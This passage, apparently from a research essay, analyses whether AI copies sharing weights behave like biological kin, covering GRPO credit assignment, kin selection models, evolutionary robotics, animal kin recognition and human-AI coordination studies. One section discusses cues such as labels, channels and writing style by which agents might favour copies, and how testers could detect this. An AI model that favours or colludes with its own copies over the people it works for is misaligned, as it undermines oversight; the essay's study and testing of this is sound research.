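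*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) reports the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that copies are kin. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played its four neighbours. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it got −D and the defector got 1 + D. This is a donation game with c = D and b = 1 + D. One network estimated the value of each action for all 900 agents, and each agent's reward was its own average payoff.

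Cooperation survived when agents explored little and collapsed as they explored more, especially at high values of D. Weng and Lee split the agents at random into ten groups with a network each, so an agent's neighbour had only about a one-in-ten chance of being its copy. This consistently reduced the collapse, whereas it should have hurt cooperation if sharing weights worked like relatedness. Cooperation also disappeared when random links replaced the grid, even though all 900 agents shared one network. Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, in which the internal patterns for cooperating and defecting became entangled.

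### Copies that compete for credit

Training can also set copies against each other. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a policy gradient method for language models. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, calls it the de facto standard. The model makes G separate attempts at one question, and each attempt receives a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends leaving out the division, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. What remains is

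advantage = own reward − average reward of the group

All G attempts come from the same weights, so the group consists of copies. Each copy normally answers the question alone and cannot affect another's reward, so comparing its reward with the group average only reduces noise.

Suppose, however, that designers put the G attempts into one environment where they could help each other, and kept this scoring. The following calculation is the author's own and not a published result. One attempt helps another:

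1. The helper's reward falls by c and the recipient's rises by b.
2. The group's total rises by b − c, so its average rises by (b − c)/G.
3. The helper's advantage changes by −c − (b − c)/G.

With eight attempts, b = 3 and c = 1, the change is −1.25, which is worse for the helper than the −1 under separate returns. Helping raises the group's average return, which training subtracts from the helper's own. Subtracting an average from earlier in training would have left the gradient at −1, because current attempts can't change that average.

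An attempt's own reward enters its advantage with weight 1 directly and −1/G through the average, which makes (G − 1)/G. Each other attempt's reward enters with weight −1/G. Dividing the second weight by the first gives:

effective relatedness = −1/(G − 1)

A related method subtracts only the average reward of the other attempts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this yields the same advantages multiplied by G/(G − 1). The ratio can then be read directly from the weights, which are 1 for an attempt's own reward and −1/(G − 1) for each of the others.

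For a pair of attempts, effective relatedness is −1, the same as between opposing heroes in OpenAI Five at full team spirit:

| | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Both help** | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| **Only the first helps** | −1 and 3 | −2 and +2 |
| **Neither helps** | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Two attempts that both help get no more credit than two that both refuse, because success shared by the whole group cancels out when attempts are compared. Training also favours an attempt that gives up 1 unit of reward to reduce another's by more than G − 1, where G is the number of attempts in the group. That threshold is 1 in a pair and 7 in a group of eight.

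*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that the main variants of GRPO can be compared by what they do with the standard deviation. Dividing by it rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so a lone helper in a pair still loses credit, with an advantage of −1 against its partner's +1. In larger groups the figures would differ from those above, because helping changes the standard deviation as well as the average.

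### Competition between relatives

The value −1/(G − 1) has the same form as the negative relatedness among N players who meet at random, and the biologists' formula gives it for any well-mixed population of N animals. A random member of the population, with the actor included, is the actor itself with probability 1/N. If Q is the probability that the actor shares a gene with any other member, the population average is

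Q̄ = 1/N + Q(N − 1)/N

and (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄) comes to −1/(N − 1) for any Q below 1, however similar the animals are.

Harming a rival frees up places in the next generation, and the actor's own offspring take some of them. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that, counting this gain, indiscriminate harm evolves only when it benefits the actor overall, which makes it selfish. They therefore reject some biologists' conclusion that small populations should evolve spite, in which an animal harms itself to harm others. Proposed examples of spite included "super-territories", which are larger than their owner needs and keep rivals out.

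The same correction applies to interacting attempts under GRPO. Advantages in a group add up to zero, just as offspring in a population of fixed size compete for a fixed number of places. An attempt that lowers another's reward also lowers the group average, which raises its own advantage. This training would produce competition for credit, but no particular hostility towards copies.

Competition can cancel the effect of kinship even in large populations. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) models animals that tend to stay where they were born. Their neighbours are relatives, which should favour helping, but relatives also compete for the same space. In the model, N females breed on each patch. An altruistic act reduces the actor's offspring by c and gives the females on the patch, including the actor, b extra offspring in total. Each daughter stays on the patch with probability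 s or leaves for a distant one, and then all the females on each patch compete for its N breeding places.

Let R be a mother's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. If reproduction is asexual, the act changes her inclusive fitness by

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R

The first two terms are the ordinary cost and benefit, and the third is the effect of competition. The b − c extra offspring each stay on the patch with probability s. The competitors they displace were born there with probability s, and those born there have an average relatedness of R to the actor.

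R itself depends on how many females stay. Two offspring born on the same patch are sisters with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are related, again by R on average, only if both their mothers were born there, which has probability s². So

R = 1/N + s²R(N − 1)/N

Putting this into the expression for inclusive fitness reduces the condition for altruism to b/N > c. The left side includes only the share of the benefit that comes back to the actor, not the benefits to her neighbours, so she must gain more from the act than she loses.

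With four females per patch and 90% of daughters staying, relatedness R is about 0.64. Helping spreads only if b exceeds 4c, the same threshold as among strangers. A calculation that ignored competition would put the threshold at about 1.6c. If fewer daughters stay, relatedness and competition fall together, and the threshold remains 4c.

According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer if relatedness is measured relative to the animals with which the actor's family competes. When attempts interact under GRPO, those competitors are the other attempts in the group. They are all copies, so a copy is no more closely related to the actor than the actor's competitors are.

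The cancellation in Taylor's model is exact only under the model's assumptions. Taylor showed that altruism can evolve among offspring that interact just before they disperse, because the beneficiaries then compete elsewhere. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists other exceptions, such as groups that can expand and relatives that leave together to found a new group. Designers could do something similar for interacting attempts by running several teams on the same task and comparing each team's total with the average over all teams. Helping a teammate would then raise the credit of everyone on the team, and the negative relatedness would apply only between teams.

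### What a shared network makes possible

Sharing weights still matters to how well agents work together, because it restricts which combinations of behaviour they can produce. Kuba and colleagues constructed a case in which the restriction is very costly. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team scores 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and otherwise scores nothing. Agents with separate weights can learn to score 1 every time. Copies with no way of telling themselves apart must all choose 1 with the same probability, and the best they can do is toss fair coins. They then succeed with probability

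2/2ⁿ

which is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and about 0.002 for ten. These agents have a full team reward and identical weights, so the kinship analogy would predict ideal partners.

Labels that identify the agents remove this restriction in principle. Terry and colleagues prove that a single policy can then reproduce any collection of separate policies, because labelled agents never receive the same observation and the policy can act differently for each one. In one such collection, agent 1 always refuses to help and agent 2 always helps agent 1, so sharing a network does not prevent one agent from exploiting the other.

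Labels can also undo the effect of changing both copies together. Suppose they let the network set agent 1's probability of helping separately from agent 2's. If evolution strategies use only agent 1's return as the score, they train agent 1 to refuse and agent 2 to help. Using the average of both agents' returns still trains both to help, but that average is a team reward.

A network does not always learn what it can represent. Christianos and colleagues tested labelled agents that could not observe their own colour but had to move to the landmark that matched it. Performance fell sharply with as few as three colours, and widening the network did not solve the problem. Updates for one agent's objective erased what agents with different goals needed. The researchers compare this to a restaurant's cooks and waiters, who have little to learn from each other's experience.

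Their remedy, selective parameter sharing, sorts the agents into groups before training. One network learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward from its label, and a clustering algorithm then groups agents for which the network makes these predictions in similar ways. Each group gets its own network. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead give each group a different part of one network. In both methods, agents share weights because they have similar tasks, whereas in kin selection, relatives share interests because they share genes.

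Separate networks can also cause problems, even under a team reward. In another example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents each choose a number, and the team's reward is the product of the two. They start at −0.25 and 0.25 on average, for an expected reward of about −0.06. The first agent would do better with a higher number and the second with a lower one. If only one of them moves by 1 in its better direction, the reward rises to about 0.19, but if both do, it falls to about −0.56. Kuba and colleagues avoid this by updating the agents in turn, so that each update accounts for the earlier ones.

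*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest guarantee for shared weights. It applies to interchangeable agents that use the same strategy and always receive the same payoff. If no small change to the common strategy improves that payoff, then no agent can improve it by changing alone, however large the change. The proof is by contradiction. If one agent could gain by switching to some action, all the agents could shift a tiny amount of probability to that action. It would then be far more likely that exactly one of them switches than that several do, so the common payoff would rise, contradicting the assumption that no small change improves it.

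The guarantee has limits even for teams. If two identical taxis must serve two destinations and share a strategy, they do best by each tossing a coin to choose where to go. But if one taxi starts to favour a destination, the other does best by always going to the second destination, so the arrangement is unstable when both can change their strategies. Emmons and colleagues found this kind of instability in 36% to 60% of randomly generated games, depending on the size of the game.

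The proof does not hold when payoffs are separate. In the donation game, the best common strategy is for both copies to help, which earns each of them 2. Either copy could earn 3 by refusing alone, but its partner would then get −1, and the average would fall from 2 to 1. The best shared strategy can therefore still leave each copy with an incentive to abandon it. Emmons and colleagues left the prisoner's dilemma out of their experiments because giving both players the same payoff would destroy its essential structure.

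### Weights or update rule

Effective relatedness is therefore a property of the update rule. Copies with identical weights can have an effective relatedness of 1, 0 or −1, depending on how training assigns credit, and agents that share no weights can have an effective relatedness of 1. Shared weights make copies related in this sense only when training tests changes that affect the copies together and scores the results.

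Relatives tend to share the differences that natural selection acts on, because those differences are inherited. Copies of a network have the same weights but usually don't share the differences that training acts on, because most training methods vary actions and each copy chooses its actions separately.

Developers may still select on whole sets of weights without using evolution strategies. Suppose they train several versions of a model with separate returns, test each version in groups of its own copies, and keep the one with the best average result. The updates within each run push towards refusing to help, but the final choice favours the version whose copies help each other most. This choice depends on the differences that remain between versions after training, so it cannot favour helping if every version has learned never to help.

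## How evolved altruism finds its recipients

Hamilton's rule gives the relatedness above which natural selection favors helping. No animal can measure relatedness, so a helper needs some habit or cue that directs its help to relatives more often than to others.

With limited dispersal, animals stay near their birthplace, so their neighbours are mostly kin and a helper can help whoever is close. Kin recognition relies on a cue that relatives tend to share, such as a smell or an upbringing in the same nest. A greenbeard gene gives its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and makes them recognise the label in others and help them, so help goes to other carriers of the gene whether or not they are kin. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, Hamilton thought of the idea and Richard Dawkins named it.

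Outsiders can benefit from all of these by living in the right place or showing the right cue.

### Altruism without recognition

Simulated robots have evolved altruism without being able to recognise one another. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots that pushed tokens to a white wall. A robot could push a small token alone and earn one point. A large token needed at least two robots and earned every team member one point. A robot that pushed a large token therefore gained no more from it than its idle teammates, and could fall behind a teammate that pushed a small one in the meantime.

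The researchers varied both the teams and the method of selection. A team consisted either of ten copies of one genome or of ten different genomes. Robots reproduced in proportion either to their own scores or to their team's total. Each combination ran 20 times, with 100 teams and 300 generations. When the arena held six small tokens and four large ones, the best teams collected a higher proportion of these:

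| | Selection on individual scores | Selection on team totals |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical robots** | Large tokens | Large tokens |
| **Different robots** | Small tokens | Large tokens |

Either shared genes or a shared score was enough for altruism to evolve. Similarly, agents can learn to help through either evolution strategies applied to copies of an agent or team rewards.

Mixed teams selected on their total scores, however, performed poorly at all the tasks, because a bad genome could score well by being in a good team. Mixed teams selected on individual scores did best when the arena held only small tokens, but this advantage came from testing ten times as many genomes. It disappeared when Waibel and colleagues gave identical and mixed teams the same number of genomes and trials.

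In another experiment, mixed teams under individual selection evolved under a rule that gave five points to each of the two robots that moved a large token. They came to collect mostly large tokens. At generation 300, the researchers changed the rule to give one point to each of the ten team members instead. A large token was still worth ten points to the team, but by generation 500 the robots were collecting mostly small ones, and team scores had fallen.

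In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, the same researchers let a robot that had brought home a food item either keep it, for a reward of c, or share it, which split a reward of b among the seven other robots in its group. They tested every combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of c to b, each in 20 separate populations for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half their food, as they had at the start.

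These robots all looked the same, started from random positions and had no memory of past encounters, so they could not favour their kin. Relatedness depended entirely on how the researchers put groups together. For a relatedness of about 0.75, a group had seven copies of one robot and a single unrelated one, which got the same portion of every shared item as the copies did. Including it lowered the group's average relatedness, which made sharing less likely to evolve, but where sharing did evolve, the copies could not exclude the unrelated robot.

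Unrelated partners can also evolve to avoid helping. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes robots that always worked in pairs, either with a clone or with a random member of the population. Helping rose to high levels between clones. Robots with random partners helped less often when they could see their partner than when the researchers made it invisible and any help was accidental.

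### Staying close to kin

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, let families form by themselves, whereas the researchers in those earlier experiments decided which robots would live together. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a 100-by-100 grid, where they ate plants, used energy to move and reproduced when they had enough of it, without a fitness score. Newborns appeared beside their parent and inherited its neural network weights with small random changes.

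An agent could also feed the agent in front of it by giving up 20 units of its own energy, nearly a third of what a newborn started with. Feeding did nothing for the giver's survival. In some runs, the researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from plants or making their attempts to eat or move fail. Where being fed lengthened infants' lives more, agents fed each other more and directed more of the food to their own offspring than chance encounters would explain. The benefit of being fed accounted for only about 25% of the variation in feeding and 12% of the variation in selectivity (both on a logarithmic scale).

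The designers gave every agent a signal that marked its own offspring, so recognition did not have to evolve. Removing this signal weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much agents fed others. Placing newborns at random on the grid weakened it much more, so Taylor-Davies and colleagues conclude that proximity mattered more than recognition. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because random placement also made the signal less useful. Agents can feed only those next to them, so a parent whose child is born far away has little use for the signal. Without the signal, a parent could still see which agents were infants, and the infant beside it was often its own.

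Helping whoever is nearby is not always enough for altruism to evolve. *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) tested this in Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space on a grid. A program that donated energy gave up 5 units and the recipient gained 50, so under Hamilton's rule selection should have favoured donation when relatedness was above 0.1. Offspring stayed close to their parents, so neighbours were likely to be relatives, but selection still worked against programs that donated to random neighbours.

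Local competition is a likely reason. A new program took a cell in its parents' neighbourhood, replacing any program already there, so extra offspring displaced other relatives, as in Taylor's model of animals that stay where they were born. In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' world, newborns took empty squares and the population limit applied to the whole grid, so feeding an infant probably did less harm to other relatives.

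### Outsiders in the nest

Songbirds usually feed the chicks in their nest, which are nearly always their own. The common cuckoo takes advantage of this by laying its eggs in other birds' nests. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports 276 known host species. The young cuckoo pushes the host's eggs or chicks out of the nest, and at a week old it can beg as loudly as a whole brood. The foster parents share no recent ancestry with it but give it all the care their own young would have had.

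Many hosts are much better at recognising eggs. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* describes an evolutionary race in which hosts get better at spotting foreign eggs and parasites lay better imitations. In *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage*, birds that already had chicks still rejected 14 of 17 model eggs.

Rejecting chicks is riskier than rejecting eggs, because a parent that learned what its young look like from a parasite's chick might then reject its own. *Are Female Starlings Able to Recognize the Scent of Their Offspring?* offers this as a possible reason why starlings, which often lay in each other's nests, show no preference for their own chicks' scent. Starlings do throw out eggs that appear before the female has started laying, when none can be hers, but they rarely reject any after that.

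A simple model shows how the risk of mistakes affects whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose that a share q of an animal's neighbours are unrelated to it and the rest are its clones. If it helps everyone, it wastes c on each outsider. If it checks first, suppose it spots every outsider but mistakes a clone for one with probability e, which loses a net benefit of b − c each time. Checking pays when

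q × c > (1 − q) × e × (b − c)

With b = 3, c = 1 and 40% outsiders, checking is worthwhile as long as the animal mistakes fewer than a third of its clones for outsiders. With 1% outsiders, the limit falls to about one in 200. With no outsiders, checking gains nothing and every mistake is a loss.

Aphids reproduce by cloning for much of the year, and in some species a colony lives in a gall, a hollow growth on a plant. Young soldiers defend the gall. Science News' *Aphids with Attitude* reports that Abbot, Moran and colleagues worked out how to tell the clones of cottonwood aphids apart and found that about 40% of the daughters in a typical gall had come from another gall. When the team staged attacks on the galls, the newcomers behaved selfishly, so the residents' soldiers were protecting aphids that did little in return.

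Horned aphids are a good test of whether life among close relatives makes animals treat outsiders better. They live in dense groups on bamboo leaves and duel over feeding sites by butting heads. Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025), in *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, found an average relatedness of 0.79 between opponents, and 42 of the 75 pairs they tested were clones. Opponents were no more or less related than random pairs from the same colonies. Duels lasted about three minutes between clones and two and a half minutes between other pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and relatedness did not affect who won.

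Age did matter, with the older aphid winning 50 of the 60 duels between aphids of different ages. Uematsu and colleagues suggest that the duels let a young aphid find out with little effort whether its opponent is closer to reproducing and, if so, give up the feeding site to it. When the opponent is kin, the loser benefits indirectly. On this account, outsiders benefit from a habit that evolved among relatives, because the aphids do not distinguish them from clones.

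*Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition*, a study of pea aphids, notes that clonal organisms can often tell kin from non-kin and adjust how strongly they compete in response. It adds that mixing between clones can hinder the evolution of altruistic soldiers.

Ants work for their nestmates all their lives but often attack members of their own species from other colonies. They recognise nestmates by a colony odour, which comes partly from genes and partly from contact and shared surroundings. Some ants exploit this by stealing pupae from other colonies. The workers that emerge learn the odour of the nest they hatch in and work for their captors.

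High relatedness makes helping insiders more worthwhile, but it does not determine how animals treat outsiders. Horned aphids treat outsiders like fellow clones, while ants attack them. The model suggests that the difference depends on how often outsiders turned up in the past, how much harm they did and how reliably animals could identify them.

### Markers of the helping gene

A greenbeard gene could in principle avoid all mistakes about kinship, because it responds to copies of itself in other individuals. Biologists have found greenbeard genes in yeast, slime moulds and fire ants. In fire ant colonies with several queens, workers that carry one version of a group of genes kill queens that lack it.

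*Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that a mutant with a greenbeard's label but not its helping behaviour receives help without giving any, and so spreads. Greenbeards should therefore be rare unless one gene, or a few closely linked ones, produces both the label and the behaviour.

When food runs out, single slime mould cells gather into a body in which some die to form a stalk and the others become spores. Cells cooperate if two of their surface proteins match. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* reports that mutants with one of the two proteins disabled cheated by forming more than their share of the spores, but only against partners that matched their other protein. Mutants that lacked both could not cheat. The cheats make few spores when they develop only with one another, which probably keeps them from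 taking over.

Clune and colleagues compared kinship, similarity and greenbeards directly as ways for evolving programs to choose whom to help. Each program had 100 instructions and could make up to 100 donations. When the only targeted option was giving to parents and offspring, programs evolved to make nearly the maximum number of donations. The researchers then added an instruction that gave to any neighbour whose code differed by fewer than 15 changes. This identified carriers of the donating code more accurately than kinship did, and programs evolved to use it about 90 times each while donating to kin fewer than 10 times.

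A greenbeard instruction donated only to neighbours that had donated through the same instruction at least once, but it lost to the similarity instruction. A program that donated once got the same treatment as one that donated 50 times, so selection favoured giving as little as possible. The researchers confirmed this by setting minimums of 1, 25, 50 and 100 donations to qualify for help. In each case, giving rose to about the minimum and stopped there. With a minimum of 100, the greenbeard instruction beat both the kinship and similarity instructions.

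Stingy programs eventually lose out even if families set no minimum for giving. A program that gives less than its relatives does well at first, because they still give to it. But its descendants gradually replace those relatives, until the only programs that treat them as kin are equally stingy. More generous families then outcompete them.

In the final version, programs gave only to neighbours that made exactly the same number of donations. This strategy also won, and generosity stayed close to the maximum for thousands of generations. Recipients differed from donors by 53 changes on average, compared with 14 for donations to kin and 7 for donations based on similarity. Programs were therefore donating to others that shared their level of generosity but little else. Clune and colleagues doubt that this exists in nature, since a single mutation would have to change an animal's generosity,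 its label and its choice of recipients together.

### Cues a trained agent could use

Learning agents can also help selectively, as Rosseau and colleagues' agents did when they could identify each opponent. An agent that works in a team could identify its teammates by a label that the designers assign, by the channel on which messages arrive, or by a familiar style of message. Each cue leads to different mistakes:

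| Cue | Who gets help by mistake | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
| **Team label** | Anyone who copies the label | A teammate whose label is missing |
| **Shared channel** | Anyone with access, including people | A teammate that writes from elsewhere |
| **Familiar style** | Copies that work for a rival, and imitators | Teammates built on another model, and most people |

A team label resembles the signal that marks offspring in the work of Taylor-Davies and colleagues. It is reliable as long as only the designers can assign it. Nothing ties the label to helpful behaviour, so it is not a true greenbeard. An outsider with the label would be treated as a teammate however it behaved, much as a host bird accepts a cuckoo's egg that matches its own.

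Helping whoever writes to a shared channel is closer to limited dispersal. The agent behaves like a bird that feeds whatever is in its nest, so an intruder can get help just by gaining access. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* notes that robots can reduce their own chances of survival to help robots with which they share information. Robots in those swarms learn from one another, so contact can make them more alike. An ordinary message channel doesn't necessarily make its users more alike, and agents with opposed goals could use the same one.

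Agents could recognise similar agents by their style, as ants do by colony odour. Style is likely to pick out copies, since agents with the same weights tend to write alike, but copies need not be teammates. When OpenAI Five played against itself, both teams used the same network, so style of play could not have distinguished teammates from opponents. *50 shades of greenbeard* (2023) studied a donation game in which players helped only those who resembled them closely enough, and altruism lasted when the comparison covered several traits. Style also has many traits, which makes it harder to fake than a single label, but language models are good at imitating styles.

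An agent whose partners were always its teammates (q = 0 in the model) had no reason to check any of these cues. But if every teammate also had the label, used the channel and wrote in the familiar style, an agent that relied on one of these cues would have earned exactly as much reward as one that helped everybody, so nobody could tell from an agent's training record which rule it had learned.

Testers can find out which cues an agent relies on to decide whom to help by separating them. For example, they might put a person into the team's channel without a team label. If the agent helps the person as it would a teammate, it does not depend on the label or on the style of other agents, though it may still depend on the channel. Testers could check that by having the same person make a request outside the channel.

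## Strangers and humans in the teammate's place

An agent that has trained only with teammates may fail to help a new partner for either of two reasons. It may not know the partner's conventions, such as what a hint means or who goes first through a doorway, or it may be able to help but give the partner's payoff no weight. Practice with varied partners can fix the first problem, but it would only make an agent with the second problem better at getting what its own reward favours.

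Most experiments with unfamiliar partners use games in which all players get the same score, S. An agent that gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and its partner's a weight of r then maximises

S + rS = (1 + r)S

As long as r is greater than −1, the action with the highest expected S is the best one for the agent, so an agent with an effective relatedness of 0 plays exactly as one with a relatedness of 1 would. A poor score in such a game is therefore evidence of inability, but a good one doesn't indicate whether the agent would give anything up for its partner. To detect unwillingness, testers need a game with separate payoffs and must record what the partner earns.

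### Private conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate inability to coordinate with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever without talking, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine. An agent from another training run settles on the same one only a ninth of the time, so the two average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time if both picked the tenth lever, which both can identify.

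Other-Play changes self-play by shuffling the labels of interchangeable things separately for each player. The players can't learn to agree on one of the nine interchangeable levers, because its label for one player doesn't reliably match its label for the other. The only lever they can reliably choose together is the one worth 0.9.

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other costly hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and compared self-play scores with cross-play, in which agents play with partners from different training runs:

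| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Standard, plus predicting which cards are playable** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Other-Play, plus predicting which cards are playable** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffled the colours, which made most such codes useless. All four methods used the same team reward, so the weight on the partner's payoff cannot explain the differences in cross-play.

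Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

Shuffling the colours did not remove every private code, and larger groups made the problem worse. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players.

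### Sharing a kitchen with people

Self-play has produced superhuman agents for competitive games such as Go, but it often fails to produce agents that cooperate well with humans. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An agent that expects perfect play from its opponent gains when a human opponent makes a mistake, but if it expects perfect play from its partner, a mistake can ruin its plan. In one of their examples, the agent chooses a path that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, and gets 1 because the human takes a wrong turn.

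Carroll and colleagues trained agents to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate for 20 points. Some agents trained by self-play and others in a population of agents. Both types excelled with their training partners but did much worse with a program that imitated human players. An agent trained with a similar imitation program did better.

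The pattern was weaker but still present with 60 human participants. The agent that had trained with the imitation program outscored the others in three of five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The gap narrowed because people, unlike the imitation program, could adapt to an agent's odd habits.

Some of the failures looked selfish but came from the agents' poor models of their partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents without human training data usually expected traffic to flow in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. A blocked cook delivers no soup, so the agent lost as much reward as its partner did. In another kitchen, self-play agents waited at their usual pot for the human to deliver the soup while the human filled a different pot. Giving these agents more weight on their partners' scores would not have changed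 what they did.

A team score can also leave out what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The agent, which had trained with a varied population of other agents, still added onions, producing worthless mixed soups. Both players lost points, so the mistake still shows inability rather than unwillingness. A test of willingness would need a person whose favourite soup earned the team less than onion soup. An agent that maximised the team score would then have a reason to ignore the person's wishes even if it understood them.

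### Practice in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on many layouts, which might force it to learn more general ways to cooperate. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did so with software that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The agents trained only by self-play, so they never met a new partner even though the kitchens kept changing.

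This can help in a smaller game where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must move to different goal squares. Agents trained on one fixed map in separate self-play runs may head for the same square when paired. Jha and colleagues trained other agents on maps whose starting and goal positions changed every episode. Paired with unfamiliar partners on the original map, which they had also never seen, these agents scored 0.931. A perfectly adaptable player would have scored 0.955.

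Jha and colleagues attribute the improvement to the changing kitchens, which prevent agents from relying on a memorised sequence of moves. An agent trained in a single kitchen can learn to go to the third square from the left and pick up whatever is there. When the kitchen keeps changing, an agent has to learn the task itself, including how to respond to its partner's position.

Eighty people then played in two of the hardest original kitchens, 40 in each. The agents trained in varied kitchens had not trained in either of these two, but they outscored population-trained agents that had. These agents scored lower than the leading specialised method, which had also trained in the two kitchens, but people rated them the most adaptable and least frustrating partners and collided with them least often.

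These ratings reflect a person's own payoff better than the score does, because collisions can annoy a player more than they lower the team's score. Jha and colleagues noticed that the agents got out of people's way even when this earned fewer points. But training never rewarded the agents for a human's comfort. They probably gave way because doing so had raised the team score in many other kitchens, so this behavior is not evidence that they gave any weight to what the person wanted.

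### Programs written for strangers

In some games, the best cross-play results now come from language models that write game-playing programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), each model received the rules of a game and had two hours to write and test a program. The program had to work well with other programs that the model could not see, so the model could test it only with programs of its own. The model's weights did not change during this time.

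One of the games was Overcooked V2, a set of kitchens designed to expose problems with unfamiliar partners. Average scores over its six layouts were:

| Method | With its own training partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard self-play** | 171 | −17 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 179 | 170 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. In the card game Yokai, programs written by both models in the table beat the average score of human pairs under the same rules, although the human average came from only 25 games.

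Greater capability did not remove the problem by itself. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest possible self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with themselves but whose scores fell more when paired with a stranger. These models were better at both inventing and avoiding private conventions, and the instruction determined which they did.

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues paired the programs with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. The bot scores 21.05 when paired with itself. Claude Fable's programs scored 14.87 with the bot, and 20.25 after the model received a written guide to the conventions. The guide added knowledge without changing any reward, so most of the original gap must have been due to inability.

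Results with the same bot show a weakness of cross-play as a test. An earlier method scored 24.43 when its agents played with partners from other runs, well above the written programs' best of 21.11, but only 4.41 with the bot. Separate runs of one method can learn the same conventions without being any better prepared for outsiders. Language models have a further advantage because they learn from overlapping collections of human text and may share many expectations before a game begins. Prior knowledge of the tests is unlikely to explain all of the results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts. All the partners in these experiments were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

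### Strangers with payoffs of their own

When agents have separate payoffs, researchers can test whether they help strangers when doing so lowers their own reward. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained groups of agents in 21 games and then placed them among unfamiliar bots. Each of the three learning methods they used had a version that rewarded agents for their own results and, except in purely competitive games, a version that rewarded them for the group's average, which gives an effective relatedness of 1.

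In one game, eight players walk around collecting tokens that commit them to cooperating or defecting. When two of them meet, they receive the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The average scores of the tested agents, taken over the three learning methods, were:

| Company | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Training partners only** | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| **Six tested agents with two cooperating bots** | 10.8 | 13.1 |
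| **Six tested agents with two defecting bots** | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| **One tested agent with seven cooperating bots** | 26.8 | 5.7 |

Group reward nearly tripled the score among training partners, but two defectors were enough to wipe out the gain. Leibo and colleagues attribute similar losses in other games to agents trained with group reward having practised only cooperation, which left them open to exploitation.

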